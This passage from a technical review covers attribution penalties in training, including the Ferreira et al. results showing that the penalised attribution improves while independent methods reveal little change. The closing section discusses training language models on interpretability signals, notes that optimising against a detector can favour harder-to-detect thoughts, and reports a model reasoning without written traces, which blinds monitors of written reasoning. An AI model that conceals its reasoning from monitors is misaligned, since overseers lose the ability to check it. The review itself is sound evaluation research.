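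Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking the model directly, by running it on many changed inputs. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, $n$ random changes within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

When the fraction is 0.1, 22 changes give a probability of about 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in the output with a probability above 90%. That is far too many for one training step, but the feature-swapping penalty described above can spread such changes over all of training.

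### Proxies for the marked feature

Even a network that truly ignores the marked feature can get the same information from another feature. Suppose a feature 3 always equals feature 2. For example, feature 2 could be a mark that an X-ray machine prints in the corner of its images, and feature 3 the contrast of that machine. If the network outputs feature 3, feature 2 has an attribution of zero with every baseline and on every hybrid input. This attribution is correct, but the reference is incomplete because it doesn't mention feature 3.

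The penalty itself can cause a model to match the reference without relying on the right features. If the output is $w_2x_2+w_3x_3$, a penalty on feature 2 reduces $w_2$, and the task loss is just as low when $w_3$ compensates.

Kumar and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether attributions should reveal proxies. Some researchers want a feature to get credit if the model's other inputs predict its value, as a postcode can predict a person's race. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature when changing it has no effect on the model's output. The conditional value function gives such credit, while the baseline versions do not.

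Conditional credit also depends on how many copies of a feature the data contain. Suppose features A and B each contribute 0.6 when added first and 0.2 when added second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4. If the data also contain C, an exact copy of B, the formulas of Kumar and colleagues give 0.33 to A and 0.23 each to B and C. The model's predictions are the same, but a squared penalty on B's value falls from 0.16 to about 0.05. Anyone who uses such a penalty should therefore treat known copies as one feature.

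When the intended feature also agrees with the spurious ones, conditional credit is split equally among them whichever one the network outputs, so it cannot identify the right network. Hickey and colleagues tested a fairness penalty that acts on the gap between groups' average scores and does cover proxies. But if the spurious feature matches the label perfectly, the gap between groups is also the gap between classes, so closing it would remove the network's ability to predict the label.

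Breaking the correlation in the data is more reliable. Once feature 1 sometimes differs from features 2 and 3, the task loss is lower for a network that uses feature 1, so nobody has to list every proxy. Viviano and colleagues and *Where Not to Learn* tested an artificial version of this by changing image backgrounds, which often improved performance but sometimes lowered it. Changing the background removes only the proxies in it, and only examples from other sources can separate a proxy inside the object from the label.

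## Checking the trained model with tests the loss did not use

The mismatch penalty cannot reveal any of the failures described in the previous section, because it is at or near zero in all of them. An attribution from an ordinary network is evidence about that network because nothing in training favoured a particular attribution. The penalty favours attributions that match the reference, so a good match after training is only weak evidence about the network.

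Some made-up figures show how much evidence this can cost. Suppose half of a group of ordinary networks rely on a spurious feature. Its attribution is close to zero in 90% of the networks that ignore the feature and in 10% of those that use it. A network with a near-zero attribution then has a 90% chance of ignoring the feature. Now suppose that penalised training raises the two shares to 99% and 90%, and that half of the networks still rely on the feature. The chance becomes

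$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.90}\approx 52\%,$$

which is hardly better than the 50% that applied before anyone looked at the attribution.

A bad score is still informative, because a non-zero Baseline Shapley value means that the network uses the feature on some hybrid input. Held-out examples can reveal memorised attributions, but the penalty misses the same kinds of problem on them as it does in training.

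### Training on one attribution and testing with others

Ferreira and colleagues directly tested whether the effect of a penalty carries over to other attribution methods, and presented the work in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa-Base, a pretrained language model that can process long texts, to classify 6,920 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used a fixed rule to turn people's ratings of individual phrases into highlights. To measure accuracy under distribution shift, they used 399 complete film reviews and 5,000 reviews from each of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon's film and television section.

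Ferreira and colleagues trained separate networks with penalties on top-layer attention, attention rollout, and inputs times gradients. For testing, they added two methods that are too slow to use in training. ALTI estimates how much each word contributes to the output of each attention block, then combines the results across layers. DecompX splits the network's internal representation of a text into one part per input word and follows the parts through all the layers. They ran DecompX with and without the final classification step, for a total of six tests. On ordinary networks, DecompX and ALTI had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, so it is reasonable to use them to check the other methods.

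The table shows results for training with a fixed penalty weight and for training with a limit that forces the penalty close to its minimum. The agreement scores are AUCs, in per cent, that measure how well the attributions rank highlighted words above the others. The shifted F1 is the mean over the four shifted datasets. All figures are averages over 15 training runs, except possibly the agreement scores. DecompX here means the version without the classification step.

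| Penalty | F1, same source | F1, shifted | Attention | Rollout | Inputs × gradients | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 90.1 | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Attention, fixed weight | 94.3 | 91.0 | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Rollout, fixed weight | 94.1 | 90.9 | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Inputs × gradients, fixed weight | 94.1 | 90.4 | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
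| Attention, limit | 94.5 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, limit | 91.1 | 88.1 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Inputs × gradients, limit | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

With a fixed weight, the attention penalty raised agreement by 43 points when measured with attention, but by only 0.3 points when measured with DecompX. Someone who looked only at attention would have concluded that the network had learned to rely on the highlighted words. On 50 Yelp reviews that Ferreira and colleagues highlighted with help from a language model, agreement also rose from 51.9 to 69.7 when measured with attention, but fell from 51.5 to 50.7 when measured with inputs times gradients.

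Top-layer attention is easy to change in isolation because each layer of the network mixes information from different words. By the top layer, the representation at a highlighted word's position also contains information from the rest of the sentence, so the network can attend only to highlighted positions and still use the other words. When scored layer by layer, the attention penalty improved agreement only in the top layer, which is consistent with this explanation.

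Rollout is harder to satisfy in this way. It multiplies together one matrix per layer,

$$R=\prod_l\big(\tfrac12A^{l}+\tfrac12 I\big),$$

where $A^l$ contains the attention weights of layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the information that each position carries forward unchanged. A penalty on $R$ acts directly on the attention weights in every layer. With a limit on the penalty, agreement rose under every method, including a gain of 23.8 points under DecompX. However, F1 fell by about three points on sentences from the original source and by two points on the shifted datasets.

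Greater reliance on highlighted words does not explain the gains in accuracy. The fixed-weight rollout penalty raised F1 on shifted data by 0.8 points while hardly changing any of the attributions, and the networks whose attributions changed most became less accurate. Agreement with the highlights did not predict which training runs would do well on shifted data, even when Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement on the shifted data itself.

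The gains came largely from avoiding bad runs. On complete film reviews, the fixed-weight attention penalty raised F1 from 91.0 to 93.1 and reduced the standard deviation across runs from 4.4 to 2.4. Over 15 runs with the penalty and 15 without, this gain is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The gain on Yelp was smaller, from 94.4 to 95.1, but it was about 2.4 standard errors.

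The drops in performance under a limit don't show that relying on the right words is harmful. A milder limit might have reduced performance less, and the data contained no known spurious feature for the penalty to suppress. According to Kamp and colleagues, highlights cover 46% of the words in this dataset, so a network that relies almost entirely on them makes little use of more than half of the text. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one task and one pretrained model.

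None of the penalties acted on Shapley values, which change only if some of the network's outputs change. The penalty on inputs times gradients is the closest comparison because it also depends on the whole network. Under a limit, it raised agreement by 30.8 points on its own measure but by only 7.3 points under DecompX, so depending on the whole network did not guarantee that the gain would carry over fully to another measure.

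Agreement under a second attribution method is not conclusive either, so a check must also look at the network's predictions. Ferreira and colleagues also trained networks on the penalty alone, without the loss for classifying reviews. When the penalty used rollout, these networks still reached an agreement of 83.3 under DecompX. Attributions can show which words influence a network's internal representations even when the network makes no good use of them.

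### A network that passes one test and fails another

Suppose a network detects two features in chest X-rays: a shadow that indicates disease and a mark that one hospital prints on its images. In the training data, the mark appears on every image with a shadow and on no others. The network predicts disease when its output is above 0.5.

| Shadow | Mark | In the training data? | Correct answer | Output |
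|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Healthy | 0.30 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Disease | 0.70 |
| Yes | No | No | Disease | 0.95 |
| No | Yes | No | Healthy | 0.55 |

With an image that has neither feature as the baseline, the Shapley value of the mark on an image with both is

$$\phi_{\text{mark}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.55-0.30)+(0.70-0.95)\big]=0 .$$

The shadow gets the full difference of 0.40. On an image with neither feature, both attributions are zero. If the reference explanation labels the hospital's mark as irrelevant, the penalty is zero on every training image, and every training prediction is correct.

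Adding the mark to a healthy patient's image raises the output from 0.30 to 0.55 and changes the prediction to disease. Adding it to an image with a shadow lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.70. The average change is zero, but the average size of the change is 0.25. On 50 diseased patients without the mark and 50 healthy patients with it, the network classifies only the diseased patients correctly, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

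A network that ignored the mark could give 0.70 for every image with a shadow and 0.30 for every other image. On the training images, its predictions and attributions would be identical to those of the faulty network. To tell the two networks apart, one could compute attributions for an image with both features against a baseline with only the shadow. The mark would get −0.25 in the faulty network and zero in the network that ignores it.

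### The checking procedure

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims from interpretability methods should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A suitable claim about a penalised network is that changing the spurious feature will alter fewer than, say, 1% of its predictions. People should set such thresholds before running the tests.

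| Check | Sign of a pass | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Other attribution methods and baselines | The spurious feature's attribution shrinks under all of them | It shrinks only under the method and baseline in the loss |
| Changing the spurious feature in real examples | Outputs change no more than after a harmless edit | Predictions change, or outputs move in opposite directions in different groups |
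| Groups in which the correlation is reversed | Accuracy is close to that of the other groups | Accuracy is much lower in at least one group |
| Other random seeds | Every run passes | The average passes but some runs fail |
| Unpenalised network of equal accuracy | The penalised network responds less to the spurious feature | Both networks respond equally |

Attribution methods often disagree even about an ordinary network, so penalised and ordinary networks should be compared under the same method. Ordinary networks trained with different seeds also differ from each other, and Ferreira and colleagues measured differences against that variation. The test methods should have little in common with the one in the loss. ALTI uses attention weights, which may be why it showed part of the attention penalty's effect when DecompX showed almost none. For a network trained with expected gradients,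 Shapley values on hybrid inputs are a reasonable test. The baselines should include examples with and without the spurious feature, and the summary should average absolute attributions so that opposite signs cannot cancel.

Direct changes to the input should leave the rest of it natural. For an X-ray, that could mean copying the mark from one image to the same place on another. An equally large edit in a harmless place shows how much the editing itself disturbs the network. In text, replacing a word with another plausible word is safer than deleting it, because deletion can leave ungrammatical sentences, and Kamp and colleagues warn that models behave irregularly on these. If none of $n$ edited examples changes class, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so 300 such examples are enough to rule out a rate above 1%. The same edits should also be tried on an ordinary network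 that is known to use the spurious feature, because the test is too weak if that network passes too.

Testing the reversed groups requires dividing the test data by both the correct label and the spurious feature, and reporting accuracy for each combination. Accuracy estimates for small groups are imprecise. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about six percentage points with 100 examples and three with 400.

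When no such examples exist, people can sometimes build a test set that keeps the intended evidence and removes everything else. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, did this for networks that judged whether triangles pointed up or down. They kept only a vertical slice from the middle of each test triangle, which was a pentagon pointing the same way. A network that had learned the intended rule should still classify the pentagons correctly.

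With 50 training images, ordinary networks classified 71.3% of the pentagons correctly, compared with 59.6% for networks trained with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and 83.3% for networks trained with Tao and Shokri's own method. These figures are averages over 30 trained networks. Tao and Shokri's method alternates between training on the labels and making the network's internal features for a whole image resemble those for the marked region. The test may favour this method, since a slice of a triangle looks much like a triangle with everything outside the marked region removed. The test is still better evidence about the gradient penalty than an attribution map would be, because the penalty did not directly influence the score.

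Networks with similar accuracy can use different rules, so it is important to repeat the training. If 20% of runs produce a faulty network, there is about a one-in-three chance that five runs produce none, since $0.8^5\approx0.33$. With fourteen runs, that chance falls below 5%. Because these runs test the training method, any particular network intended for use also needs the other checks.

The penalised network should be compared with an ordinary network of equal accuracy, because a penalty can make a network worse at the task, and a worse network may respond less to every feature, including the spurious one. To find a match, the experimenter can save an ordinary network at many points during training and choose the version with the same accuracy on ordinary validation data. If the penalised network is more accurate than all of these versions, the experimenter can use the best of several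 ordinary runs. The comparison should cover both the share of predictions that change and the size of the change in output, because a less confident network has smaller changes in output. It should also include the fully trained ordinary network, because an early version may rely on different features from a finished one. The random-reference controls described earlier are still needed.

Repeated use also weakens these checks. If people choose the penalty weight by its results on edited images, those images become part of the tuning. It is better to split the edited examples and reversed groups in two, use one half for tuning, and test on the other half only once, after all choices are final. If the network fails this final test, the next attempt needs a new test set.

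### Whether to train language models on interpretability signals

Developers of large language models face a similar choice with tools that examine a model's internal activity. They could use the results in training to discourage unwanted behaviour, or reserve the tools for monitoring the finished model.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared interpretability to a test set and the usual methods of shaping a model's behaviour to a training set. He argued that developers should be very hesitant to train production models on interpretability results, because this "destroys the independence of their signal". He added that repeatedly using the same diagnostic to adjust training also leaks information, though much more slowly.

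An older version of the argument appears in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which defends the practice conditionally but describes its bad reputation as deserved. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours thoughts that are harder to detect.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor only a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more, which makes it more urgent to monitor its internal activity as an independent signal.

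The strongest case for training on these signals is that ordinary training gives developers too little control over what a model learns. Goodfire's February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, points out that a training example can teach many things besides the intended lesson. Developers now discover most of these side effects by testing the model after training, and then adjust the data. Goodfire, which was founded to develop and apply interpretability tools, argues that such tools could show what a model is about to learn from each example and let developers keep only the lessons they want.

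The essay accepts that this conflicts with using interpretability as a test, and suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. Training needs fast techniques because they run constantly, while a final test can use slower, more thorough ones. Goodfire reports that in its work on reducing false statements, a detector used during training still worked on the trained model. It also acknowledges that all its proposed solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

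Some developers build interpretability into the model from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained models to attribute their outputs to input words, human-understandable concepts and training data. Interpretability and capability both improved as they increased computing power a thousandfold, and their model Steerling-8B remained competitive with models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is good evidence that training for interpretability need not make a model much less capable. But the explanations are also a product of training, so their accuracy still needs a separate test.

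The disagreement depends largely on whether some methods stay informative after developers have trained on others. Ferreira and colleagues' much smaller-scale results give each side some support. Top-layer attention became a poor guide once it was in the loss, as Amodei's argument implies, but DecompX still exposed the problem, as Goodfire's proposal requires. Goodfire concedes that the most successful interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent a second set of tools can be.
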